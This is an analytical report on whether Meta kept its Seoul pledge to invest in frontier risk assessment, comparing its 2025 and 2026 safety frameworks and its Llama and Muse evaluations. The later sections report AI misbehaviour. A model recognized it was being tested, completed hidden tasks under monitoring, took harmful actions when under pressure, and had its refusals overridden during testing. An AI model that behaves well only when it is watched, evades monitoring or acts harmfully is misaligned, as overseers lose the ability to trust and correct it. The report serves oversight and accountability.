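# Meta's Seoul pledge to keep investing in frontier risk assessment

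## What did Meta promise in Seoul, and what would count as keeping it?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises about how companies should handle severe risks from their most advanced AI models. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. One was Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and develops the Llama and Muse families of AI models. Commitment V is to keep investing in the ability to assess severe risks, set limits on them and check that protective measures work. It specifies no amount or date, so it is harder to establish whether Meta has kept it than whether Meta published a document on time.

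The United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the summit as a sequel to the November 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park, England. Its three priorities were safety, innovation and inclusivity, according to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, an overview by the law firm Freshfields. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The companies had made their promises a day earlier. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the signatories besides Meta as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in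 February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

No regulator enforces the commitments, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed them in the same press release, said that this "voluntary commitment will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". There was already some reason to doubt such promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited a Politico report from the month before, which found that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to give the UK's AI Safety Institute early access to their models had not yet done so. A spokesperson for the British technology department said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when the magazine asked whether voluntary promises were enough and when the department would push for mandatory ones.

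One duty had a deadline. Before the next summit, which France held in February 2025, each signatory was to publish a safety framework, meaning its own rules for assessing severe risks and acting on the results. Meta published its first, the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), on 3 February. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (Meta, 2025), the post that introduced it, presents it as in line with the Seoul commitment. Although Meta met the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that runs a report card called the Seoul Tracker, counted it among the companies that had not kept every part of the promise. Meta replaced the framework in April 2026 with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

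### What the signatories agreed to

The commitments, published in full in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), apply only to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company some way behind the leaders could therefore argue that its models fall outside the promise. Meta would find this hard to argue. In its statement for the signing, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, described Llama 3 as "state-of-the-art". In October 2026, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the model of that name as "a frontier model", and Forlini (2026), in Fortune's *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, also placed the company's models at the frontier. It is less clear whether the models Meta released between Llama 3 and Muse Wonder meet the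 definition.

Commitment V refers back to the four before it, so its meaning depends on theirs:

- **Commitment I.** Companies assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, taking into account how well their mitigations work.
- **Commitment II.** They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and they monitor how close each model comes.
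- **Commitment III.** They explain how they will find and apply mitigations, which are measures that lower a model's risk, such as changing its behaviour through training or guarding its unreleased weights against theft.
- **Commitment IV.** They set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and they go ahead only if they judge that the residual risk, the risk left after mitigation, stays below it; in the extreme case they do not develop or deploy the model at all.

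A threshold here is a level of risk, set in advance, at which a company takes planned measures. Companies may define thresholds by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. For any threshold, it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.

### Reading Commitment V

In Commitment V, the signatories promised to "continually invest in advancing their ability to implement" Commitments I to IV. This is a promise to improve, so a company that runs the same tests on every new model may satisfy Commitment I each time and make no progress on Commitment V. The tests may even become less useful. An exam on laboratory biology that separated weaker models from stronger ones in 2024 is of little use to an assessor once every new model passes it. The commitment lists risk assessment, the definition of thresholds and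 the effectiveness of mitigations as parts of that ability, so a company that improved its tests but left its thresholds vague would have kept only part of the promise.

The investment "should include" processes for monitoring whether mitigations are adequate, and for finding more when they are not, so that risks remain below the thresholds. The word "remain" suggests that this work continues after release, when users find ways around a model's refusals. How much this requires depends on the thresholds each company sets under Commitment II. If Meta sets a threshold very high, it may never have to add a mitigation to stay under it.

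Under the last part of Commitment V, signatories "will contribute to and take into account" best practice, international standards and science on AI risk. A company contributes when it releases a test, a dataset or a finding that others can use. It takes account of other people's work when it adopts their methods or answers their criticism. Outsiders can see contributions fairly easily, but they can tell whether a company has taken account of others' work only if it describes its methods in enough detail to compare them with what the field knew at the time.

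Commitment V specifies no sum, headcount, share of budget, deadline or auditor, and no May 2024 baseline against which to measure later spending. The only deadline in the text is the French summit, and it applies to the framework. Even a good framework cannot fulfil Commitment V by itself, because "continually" describes conduct over time and a single document is at most the start of it. How often a company must show progress is a matter of judgement, but each major release seems a natural checkpoint, since Commitment I already requires an assessment then.

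Commitments VI and VII narrow the gap somewhat. Under Commitment VI, companies assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carrying out the first five, so a developer that badly understaffed its risk assessment would breach it even if Commitment V were too vague to establish a breach. Under Commitment VII, they are publicly transparent about how they implement Commitments I to VI, which on a plain reading includes the investment. But they may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", a limit Computer Weekly noted on the day of the signing. Meta could claim this exception more easily for a safety budget than for a rough headcount. Companies should still share withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments, but the public cannot know whether they do.

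Under the preamble, Meta, like the other companies, was free to rewrite its framework as the science developed, but it had to explain publicly what it changed and why.

### Three kinds of evidence

Because the pledge specifies neither a sum nor an auditor, outsiders have to infer the investment mostly from what it produces. They can look for three kinds of public evidence: written rules that improve from version to version, risk assessments that grow in scope and rigour from release to release, and disclosed staff, money or computing power. These should be judged separately, because a company can do well on one and poorly on another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's report card on nine AI companies, grades safety frameworks and risk assessment separately. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, but their frameworks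 got a B-, a C+ and a C respectively.

Written rules are the easiest to check. Anyone can compare two versions and see whether the later one covers more risks, defines its thresholds more exactly or binds the company more tightly. A new version may also be looser than the old one, so a rewrite counts in Meta's favour only if the content improved. But a document can't prove that anyone followed it, or that it took more than a few people and a few weeks to write. Even a complete set of headings means little. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, sorts the contents of twelve companies' frameworks into nine elements. All twelve include a policy on updates, and six, including Meta's first framework, have all nine elements. METR also keeps a separate index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*,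 where it warns that listing them does not mean it endorses their substance.

California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. That makes Meta more likely to follow its own rules. But it also makes later versions of Meta's framework weaker evidence that the company is keeping its Seoul pledge, since Meta might have had to write much of them anyway.

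Risk assessments are more direct evidence of whether Meta kept its promise. If a company tested for one type of weapon in 2024 and for several in 2026, or moved from multiple-choice questions to experiments on whether people with the model's help outperform people without it, its ability to assess risk has visibly grown. Rigour also depends on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts and extra training that testers use to bring out everything a model can do. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Tests of mitigations likewise depend on how hard the testers tried to break them. Outside testers help because a company has an interest in the results of its own tests.

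This evidence also has weaknesses, because a company chooses what to publish, and a longer report may only reflect a more capable model that needed more tests. Showing a trend requires at least two assessments, described fully enough to compare, and the later one has to be better at finding danger.

Disclosed resources would be the most direct evidence of investment. A yearly count of the people who work on severe risks, or the share of computing power that goes to testing, would show whether the effort grew. It would not show whether the effort was any good, and much would depend on what the company chose to count. For example, in its response to the Bletchley summit in 2023, before the Seoul summit, Meta wrote that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team", and gave the team's subjects as privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. It gave no figure, and those subjects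 are quite different from biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has a section on future work that lists areas where the company plans to focus "research efforts and investment" to improve its ability to implement the framework. That is close to the language of Commitment V, but it is a plan, and would count as investment only once Meta spent resources on it.

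The assessments should probably carry the most weight, since a better test directly shows a better ability to assess risk. A reasonable standard is that Meta kept Commitment V if its rules and its assessments both improved more than once after May 2024, and if the improvements covered thresholds and mitigations as well as tests. A major frontier release without a risk assessment would count heavily against Meta, as would dropping a test or safeguard without giving a reason. Given the exception in Commitment VII, missing figures on staff and money do not establish a breach, but without them we can only infer whether Meta kept the "invest" half of the promise.

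### Why open weights make this more pressing

For years Meta published the weights of its best models, which most of its American rivals did not do. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and modify it. Clegg's statement at the signing was largely about this policy. He mentioned Llama 3 and free safety tools for developers, but said nothing about thresholds or spending on risk assessment.

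The policy has since changed direction twice. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot, and *Life After Llama* counted it as a significant loss for developers, who had looked to Meta as the leading American champion of open weights. By August the company was publishing weights again, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), published in October, offers a downloadable model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two Apple desktop computers.

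A company that keeps a model on its own servers can respond to a mistake by patching the model, blocking an account or withdrawing the service. Once Meta releases a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or stop people from training the refusals out. The assessment before release is therefore the last one that can change the outcome, and it has to cover what the model could do after other people have altered it. The duty in Commitment V to keep mitigations adequate also becomes very hard to carry out, because Meta can add better safeguards to its next model but not to the copies already in circulation.

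Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation report, which it said would be available "soon". It said that the model had extra safety training and met the release thresholds of what it now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and it pointed readers to a model card, a short technical summary, for detailed results. If a reader finds a flaw in the full report, Meta can't fix the copies people have already downloaded, as it could with a hosted model.

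Meta's counterargument, which bears on the same commitment, is that open releases are "part of how safety work advances across the field". Outside researchers can examine and test a downloaded model in ways that are seldom possible with a hosted one. Publishing weights may well contribute to the science of AI risk in this way, but outsiders' findings come after the release and can make only later models safer.

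## How did Meta's written rules change between 2025 and 2026?

Meta's rules became more specific and came to cover more risks. The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 had no numerical thresholds and dealt only with people misusing a model. The Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April 2026 has a few numerical thresholds, also covers the loss of human control over AI systems, and gives two named officers responsibility for decisions. But Meta also dropped its promise to stop developing a model that reaches the critical threshold, though how much that matters is debatable.

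### The first framework, step by step

Meta started from the catastrophes it wanted to prevent and worked back to what a model would have to do to cause them. It included an outcome only if there was a plausible causal path to it, the harm would be catastrophic, existing tools could not already produce it, and its effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Six outcomes met the criteria. Three concerned cybersecurity: the automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network, the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud that does widespread economic damage. The other three concerned chemical and biological weapons, and differed in how harmful the weapon was and how skilled its makers were.

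For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios. In the fraud scenario, an AI system runs an entire scam, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than the same service costs on the black market. Meta then listed the abilities a model would need to do this, such as planning over many steps and using software tools. Testers would first check whether the model had all of them. If it did, they would test whether it would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model.

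The results placed a model at one of three thresholds:

- **Moderate.** The model gives no significant help towards a threat scenario. Meta may release it.
- **High.** The model gives significant help but does not make any scenario possible. Meta does not release it, limits access to a core research team and tries to bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical.** The model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta stops development and limits access to a small number of experts.

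Meta would pause development while it investigated whether other barriers remained between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found some, it would add them to the framework as new threat scenarios and reassess the model, whose risk level could then drop to high. If it found none, development would stay paused until Meta had adequate mitigations.

Meta expected to update the framework as the technology developed, but set no date or interval for doing so. It promised further work on better evaluations, stronger mitigations and monitoring open-source models after release.

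### Criticisms of the 2025 version

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, but found the thresholds narrow and ambiguous. It asked whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. Under Meta's definition, apparently it does not. If two companies had equally dangerous models, the attack could happen even if one of the models were unavailable, so neither would reach the critical threshold.

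The group also objected to requiring a model to have all of the enabling abilities, because a model that helped with a single important step would not meet the threshold. This objection seems stronger against the critical threshold than against the high one, which on paper required only significant help with key tasks.

It also criticized Meta for considering only misuse at a time when experts expected AI agents to be a major trend. Meta did mention that deception could make test results unreliable and that automated AI research could increase a model's abilities. But none of its six outcomes began with an AI system acting against its developer's wishes.

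Meta promised to protect critical models from hacking and theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that the second condition makes the promise nearly empty, because a company does whatever is in its commercial interest anyway. The high threshold doesn't include this condition, so Meta qualified its security promise only for its most dangerous models. Meta kept the phrase in 2026.

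The 2025 text also gave outsiders very little to check. Meta had no fixed set of evaluations and left the judgement to expert discussion and senior staff. It wrote in footnotes that the science was not good enough for definitive numerical measures, which may have been fair at the time. Under the Seoul commitments it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but nobody outside Meta could have done so from this text.

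### What Meta changed in April 2026

According to the change log Meta attached to the new version, "substantially contribute" has replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for the high and critical thresholds. A model contributes substantially if it is a material factor in the outcome, even if the outcome could have happened without it. This change addresses much of the Center for AI Policy's criticism. It is smaller than it looks at the high threshold, where the old test was already whether a model gave significant help. At the critical threshold, Meta kept "uniquely enable" for risks from deployment, but it now also treats a model as critical if developing it further could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, even if Meta never releases it.

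Meta also partly fixed a problem with the baseline. In 2025 an outcome counted as new only if existing tools could not produce it, and those tools could have included rival AI models. Meta now compares the outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI. However, its definition of an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a task, still allows the comparison group to use existing AI models. A Meta model that matched a dangerous rival model could therefore show little uplift.

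Some changes are missing from the log. In 2025 the network in the first cybersecurity scenario had to be fully patched and protected by the best security practices, but in 2026 it needs only the defences typical of its kind. That makes the scenario easier to meet, although Meta added a requirement that the attack cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta also extended one of the biological weapons outcomes to chemical weapons.

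The log also gives no reasons for the changes, although Meta promises in the same document to record a justification there, and the Seoul commitments call for one. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which Meta posted the following day, comes closest to a public explanation. In it, Meta calls the new version "more rigorous" and argues that safety work has to keep pace as models gain autonomy, but does not mention that it had removed the promise to stop.

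**Loss of control** is the new risk area. Meta defines it as people no longer being able to steer, change, contain or switch off AI systems that could have a large effect on the real world, and having no feasible way to regain control. Meta looks for two warning signs, which are that it can no longer evaluate a system's safety before deployment and that it can no longer monitor the system in use. Meta separately lists nuclear and radiological risks, and AI control of physical machinery, as subjects that need more research.

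In 2025 a "leadership team" approved releases. Now the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk are responsible, and the officer must give the director enough "human, financial, and computational resources" for state-of-the-art assessment and mitigation. This is the closest either framework comes to a promise to invest, but Meta attaches no figure to it. The officer also has a conflict of interest. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Alexandr Wang holds that post and leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the models. The institute found no stated board power over deployment decisions and no provision for an internal or external audit.

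Meta promises to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release, open or closed, with its risk assessment, test results, mitigations and reasons for deploying. It also promises to describe the "time and resources spent" on evaluation. If Meta does this in detail, outsiders will get some of the evidence on investment that they now lack. The reports are due "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", so Meta can release a model first and report later, as it did with Muse Spark Open.

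Meta now describes in some detail how testers should bring out a model's full abilities. They may use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and they give agents suitable tools and plenty of computing power. If Meta might publish the weights, they also train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable others could make it. Meta hides some tests from the teams that train the model so they cannot tune it to pass.

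Meta also gives a numerical example for mitigations. On BioTIER, an outside test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, a model above the moderate threshold must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. The minimum falls to 40% under each of a typical set of attacks on its safeguards. A model could fail on up to 60% of the questions under attack and still pass, which seems a low bar for safeguards that are supposed to bring the risk back down to moderate. Meta says it may raise the figures for more capable models or riskier deployments.

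**Updates and research.** Meta will now update the framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reason to think that the rules are inadequate or that it is not following them. It lists three research priorities:

1. improving the quality and reliability of evaluations;
2. developing more, and more robust, mitigation techniques;
3. finding more advanced ways to monitor models after deployment.

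This list is almost identical to the 2025 one. The only real difference is that the third item now covers all models, not just open-source ones. Meta does not report what progress it made on any of the three items in the fourteen months between versions, though the new numbers and testing rules suggest some progress on the first.

### How the new hacking threshold works

The clearest improvement is a test with a numerical cutoff. Meta gives a model simple hacking challenges, each with a single target and minimal defences, and allows ten independent attempts at each. The score, called pass@10, is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. A model that scores below 75% in every category of challenge is at the moderate threshold or lower.

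Suppose one model scores 60% in every category. Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower and does not have to run harder tests. A second model scores 80% in one category and 40% in all the others. The one high score is enough for Meta to provisionally rate this model's risk as high, and Meta cannot deploy it until it has run the harder tests. These tests use networks of several machines with standard defences, and real software on the scale that companies use. If the model breaks into one such network from start to finish without setting off an alert, or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software, Meta keeps the high rating. It may then deploy the model only with safeguards shown to reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

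The 75% threshold is stricter than it sounds. If all the challenges were equally hard, a model would reach it by succeeding on only about 13% of single attempts, because the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^10, where p is the chance of success on one attempt.

The result also depends on how Meta plans to release the model. For open weights, testers must include what the model can do after further training, so the same model could score 60% as a hosted service and 80% as a download. Meta would then have to do the harder tests before publishing the weights but not before offering the service. This is sensible because Meta cannot take back weights it has published.

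The rule still leaves Meta considerable discretion. It gives 75% as an example and does not specify the challenges, so an easier or harder set would change the rating. One sentence in the escalation rules also appears to reverse the test by moving models that score below the threshold on to the harder challenges, though the surrounding text makes clear that the opposite is intended. The simple challenges may also no longer separate the leading models. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser in the first half of 2026. For models that strong, the harder tests will decide the rating, and Meta describes those tests less precisely. Meta set no comparable score for chemical and biological capabilities.

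### Did Meta weaken its promise to stop?

Meta changed its measure for critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and its measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The Future of Life Institute counts Meta among four companies that have weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. It regards the old "Stop" as the only firm halt in Meta's first framework.

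On a more favourable reading, Meta wrote down what it would have done anyway. The 2025 stop applied only when Meta could not mitigate the risk, and it ended once Meta found adequate mitigations. The ban on releasing high-risk models likewise came with an instruction to reduce the risk to moderate, after which Meta could presumably release them. A rule that specifies what safeguards must achieve before work continues is more usable than an order to stop, and staff may be more willing to apply it.

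The 2026 text also still implies a pause in development. When a model reaches the critical threshold, Meta will continue development only once it has finished its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The text describes the necessary security measures as "functionally incompatible with continued active development". If Meta followed this passage strictly, work on the model would halt until the assessments were finished and the safeguards validated.

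But the table of thresholds is looser than the passage. Under the table, development may go ahead if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase Meta does not define. Meta also kept the 2025 sentence about critical models whose risk it cannot mitigate, but cut the words "stop development" from it. It replaced the limit on access to a small number of experts with a general reference to heightened access controls.

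On balance, the institute is right that the pledge is weaker, though "abandoned" would be too strong for Meta. An outsider or an employee could have told fairly easily whether Meta had stopped work on a model, but it is much harder to tell whether Meta's staff were right to find a risk acceptable. However, the earlier commitment to stop, though firm, was also of limited use because almost no model could trigger it. Meta can now reach the critical threshold through development alone, so the weaker promise may apply to more models.

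### Was there a version in between?

The change log has only two entries, for 3 February 2025 and 7 April 2026. However, AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, holds a copy of Meta's first framework labelled "Version 1.1". AGORA dates that copy to 3 February 2025, while the Future of Life Institute dates Version 1.1 to 14 July 2025.

Meta most likely made a small revision that July and did not think it worth recording. In Version 1.1, Meta still calls the text the first iteration, and it calls the 2026 text the second. The phrases that the Center for AI Policy and Johnston quoted in February 2025 also remain in Version 1.1, so Meta had not yet acted on those criticisms. There is no evidence of a substantial improvement between the two dated versions.

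Without an entry in the log, outsiders cannot tell what Meta changed in July, if it changed anything.

### How much of the new text does the law explain?

The Future of Life Institute has compared Meta's text with the duties in California's Senate Bill 53, and the two overlap considerably. The law requires developers to have a framework that covers thresholds, mitigations and internal governance, and to review it at least once a year. Developers must also publish transparency reports, which correspond to Meta's preparedness reports, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. Meta's new whistleblower protocol covers any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which is the law's wording. The new risk area also has a legal counterpart, since developers must report incidents in which a loss of control causes death or injury.

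The law also requires Meta to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework, which makes the lack of reasons in Meta's log harder to excuse.

The details Meta chose itself are better evidence that it was acting on its Seoul pledge than the parts the law required. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds, but Meta decided to set one at a 75% score on hacking challenges and to use BioTIER as a test of refusals. It also decided to train open-weight models further in dangerous subjects before testing them. These choices draw on outside research, as Commitment V requires.

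The promise of resources closely resembles one in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to give the people responsible for severe risks appropriate "human, financial and computational resources". The code also calls for a change log that explains the changes and for someone to provide independent assurance to the board. Meta declined to sign the code. It seems to have adopted the language on resources and the change log, but not the explanations or the assurance role.

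Meta also did not publish a report in the first round of the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary scheme in which AI developers describe how they manage risk. The EU code and the Hiroshima process would both have given outsiders a common format for comparing Meta's practices with its rivals'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed the EU code.

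## What risk assessments did Meta carry out for its Llama and Muse models?

Meta's published assessments became much more thorough between 2024 and 2026, but not steadily. For Llama 3, Meta ran experiments with people and reported the results. For Llama 4, the first major release under its own framework, it published hardly any results on severe risks. For Muse Spark, it published a report of more than 150 pages with scores, comparisons with other models and outside testers' findings, though it seems to have run no experiments with people. Since then, some new models have come with a full report and others apparently with none.

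### Llama 3: two experiments with people

Meta published its Llama 3 paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, in July 2024. Meta had probably begun the work it describes before the Seoul summit in May, so the paper is more useful as a baseline than as evidence that Meta kept the pledge.

The paper describes two uplift studies. In the hacking study, Meta recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experienced in offensive security and half not. Each first attempted a simulated attack using only the internet, then a different attack of similar difficulty using both the internet and the largest Llama 3 model. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Because everyone worked without the model first, practice alone could have improved the second result, so the design was biased towards finding uplift. But with only 31 people in each group, Meta could easily have missed a modest benefit.

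In Meta's chemical and biological study, teams of two with little or moderate relevant skill had six hours to plan a fictitious attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, code execution and a library of scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups. Meta concluded that the release carried a low risk, but it didn't publish the number of teams or their scores, so outsiders can't tell how large an effect the study could have missed.

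Giving the model good tools was a sound way to find out what it could do. However, Meta was about to publish the weights, which would let others train the model further, and it reported no test of a version with further training on weapons or hacking.

### Llama 4: conclusions without results

Meta released the Llama 4 weights in April 2025, two months after publishing its first framework. The model card has a short passage on each severe risk. On chemical and biological weapons, Meta wrote that it had used expert-designed evaluations and red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour, but gave no findings. On cyberattacks, it wrote that it had modelled the threats, built matching challenges and found that the models did not plausibly enable a catastrophe. It gave no scores for either risk and did not assign the models to one of the framework's three thresholds. Under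 the framework's rules, the release implies a rating of moderate.

Meta published some scores for Llama 4 Maverick a year later, when it used the model as a comparison in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Maverick scored 26.1% on a test of practical virology problems. The test's designers had found that expert virologists averaged about 22%, so a model that anyone could download was already at roughly expert level on these questions. A high test score doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon, but readers of the 2025 model card would have wanted to know about this result.

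Meta improved modestly on the Llama 4 card with a smaller release later that year, an open-weight research model for coding called Code World Model. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* reproduces the summary of the model's preparedness report. Meta tested the model for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and also for tendencies to act against its developers' intentions, which the 2025 framework did not cover. It concluded that the model added no frontier risk beyond what existing AI already posed.

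### Muse Spark: the fullest assessment

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 (*Introducing Muse Spark*) and dated the full preparedness report 28 April. The report rated chemical and biological risk as high before mitigations and moderate or lower after them. It rated cyber risk and loss of control as moderate or lower.

Several outside groups took part in Meta's assessments. SecureBio, Faculty, Frontier Design and Deloitte advised on chemical and biological testing. The security company Irregular ran hacking tests, Charlemagne Labs studied fraud, and Apollo Research looked for deception and resistance to oversight. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*, Meta also used PropensityBench, which academic researchers and Scale AI developed to test models for harmful tendencies.

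These are some of the main measurements in Meta's report:

| Test | Muse Spark | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions | 49.7% | GPT-5.4 49.5%; Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.9% |
| Obstacles to a chemical attack | 10 of 15 tasks | Best open-weight model 8 of 15 |
| Obstacles to a biological attack | 8 of 16 tasks | Best open-weight model 9 of 16 |
| Hacking puzzles (Cybench), one attempt | 65.4% | Claude Opus 4.6 93.0% |
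| Flaws in real software (CyberGym) | 43.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 66.6% |
| Complete multi-stage attacks | 0 of 10 | GPT-5.4 5 of 11 on an earlier version |
| Medals in machine-learning contests | 15.8% | GPT-5.4 18.6%; Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.7% |
| Hidden task completed under monitoring, along with the main task | 8.8% | GPT-5.4 0.8%; Claude Opus 4.6 9.2% |

For the most important tests of chemical and biological risk, Meta and Faculty listed the steps at which a real attacker would probably fail and wrote a task for each. A model passed a task if its answers earned on average at least half the available points, a level Meta called "possibly enabling". Muse Spark passed at least half the tasks in each group of tasks, and 12 of 13 on planning and logistics.

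The best open-weight model did about as well as Meta's. Meta had used this kind of comparison to argue that Code World Model added little risk, but this time it rated the risk as high. This is good evidence that the 2026 framework changed how Meta judges its models.

Meta tried fairly hard to bring out the model's abilities. It used a "helpful-only" version without the usual safety training, and when that version still refused some questions, Meta added a prompt to override the refusals. But the model had no internet access or other tools during these tests, so the scores are a lower bound, as Meta acknowledges. The scoring was also somewhat uncertain. Experts disagreed about which errors would make an attack fail, so Meta left such errors out of the reported results. Meta also gives the biological pass rate as 50% in a chart and 53% in the text.

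**Mitigations.** Meta's assistant refused 98% of the harmful questions on BioTIER, and more than 90% under each of five standard attacks on its safeguards. Both results are well above the framework's minimums. Meta chose these attacks in advance, whereas a determined person would adapt. In a separate test on general harmful requests, an AI attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark and 31.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. Meta planned to look into adaptive attacks on its chemical and biological safeguards, but had not reported any such tests.

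**Hacking.** Muse Spark solved 79% of the Cybench puzzles and 86% of a second set when given ten attempts at each puzzle. Both scores are above the framework's 75% cutoff, so the rating depended on the harder tests. Irregular found that the model could solve 19 of 27 isolated tasks but finish none of ten complete attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* broadly agrees with these results.

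Meta allowed up to 24 hours for each attempt in its own hacking tests, and checked whether its agent software was holding models back. When it ran Claude Opus 4.6 with that software on CyberGym, the model scored 72.2%, slightly higher than Anthropic had reported. This makes it less likely that Muse Spark scored lower because Meta's testing failed to bring out its full ability.

The Future of Life Institute found no mention of a human uplift trial for Muse Spark, and Meta's chapters on chemical, biological and cyber risk describe only tests of the model and reviews by experts. Meta did less on this point than it had for Llama 3. The omission matters more for hacking than for biology, where Meta assumed the worst and rated the risk as high anyway. Meta notes that a model which is reliable at single steps may give meaningful help to attackers who can handle the rest themselves. An uplift trial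 would have been the most direct way to test this, because it measures how people perform with the model.

**Loss of control.** Meta tested whether Muse Spark could speed up AI research so much that the company couldn't keep up with evaluating new models, and whether it could evade tests and monitoring. On the first question, the model won medals in far fewer than 60% of machine-learning contests, the rate Meta treats as a warning level. It usually stopped after about four of the 24 hours it was allowed, so better elicitation might have raised the score, though probably not to 60%.

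The findings on evasion are less reassuring. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark often recognized it was being tested, and did so at a higher rate than any other model Apollo had seen. Apollo warned that this made it hard to tell whether the model was behaving well only for the test. In its own follow-up, Meta found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous abilities. Muse Spark also took harmful actions in 47.7% of runs on a test of AI agents under pressure, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta's moderate rating therefore rests more on the model's limited abilities than on its behaviour. Meta deserves credit for publishing these results.

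### What came with the later releases?

Meta's promise of a preparedness report for each frontier release also covers any update that uses substantially more computing power, crosses a risk threshold or materially increases abilities in the tested areas. Meta's practice by December 2026 was mixed:

- **Muse Spark Contemplating (June).** This version has several AI agents work on a problem together. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the same three areas and keeps the same risk ratings.
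- **Muse Spark 1.1 (July).** Meta published a full evaluation report.
- **Muse Spark 1.2 (August).** There seems to be no separate report. Meta said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks", in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*.
- **Muse Glimmer (August).** Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model card, has a short preparedness section on all three areas and rates chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. The weights are open, under a permissive licence listed in NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*.
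- **Muse Spark 1.3 (September).** Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) covered the launch. Again there seems to be no separate report.
- **Muse Wonder (October).** Meta published a model card at launch. It is unclear whether the card contains everything a preparedness report should.
- **Muse Spark Open (October).** The full report was still to come when Meta published the weights.
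- **Muse Ember (November).** Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents it as a cheap model for routine work. No separate report is apparent, though a model this small may not count as frontier AI.

It is unclear whether Muse Spark 1.2 needs a full report, because better coding can also make a model better at hacking. Muse Wonder clearly needs one. Meta built it on a larger base model and found that it did better on unfamiliar tasks than expected from the trend for Muse Spark 1.3, so earlier tests of Muse Spark are a poor guide to its risks.

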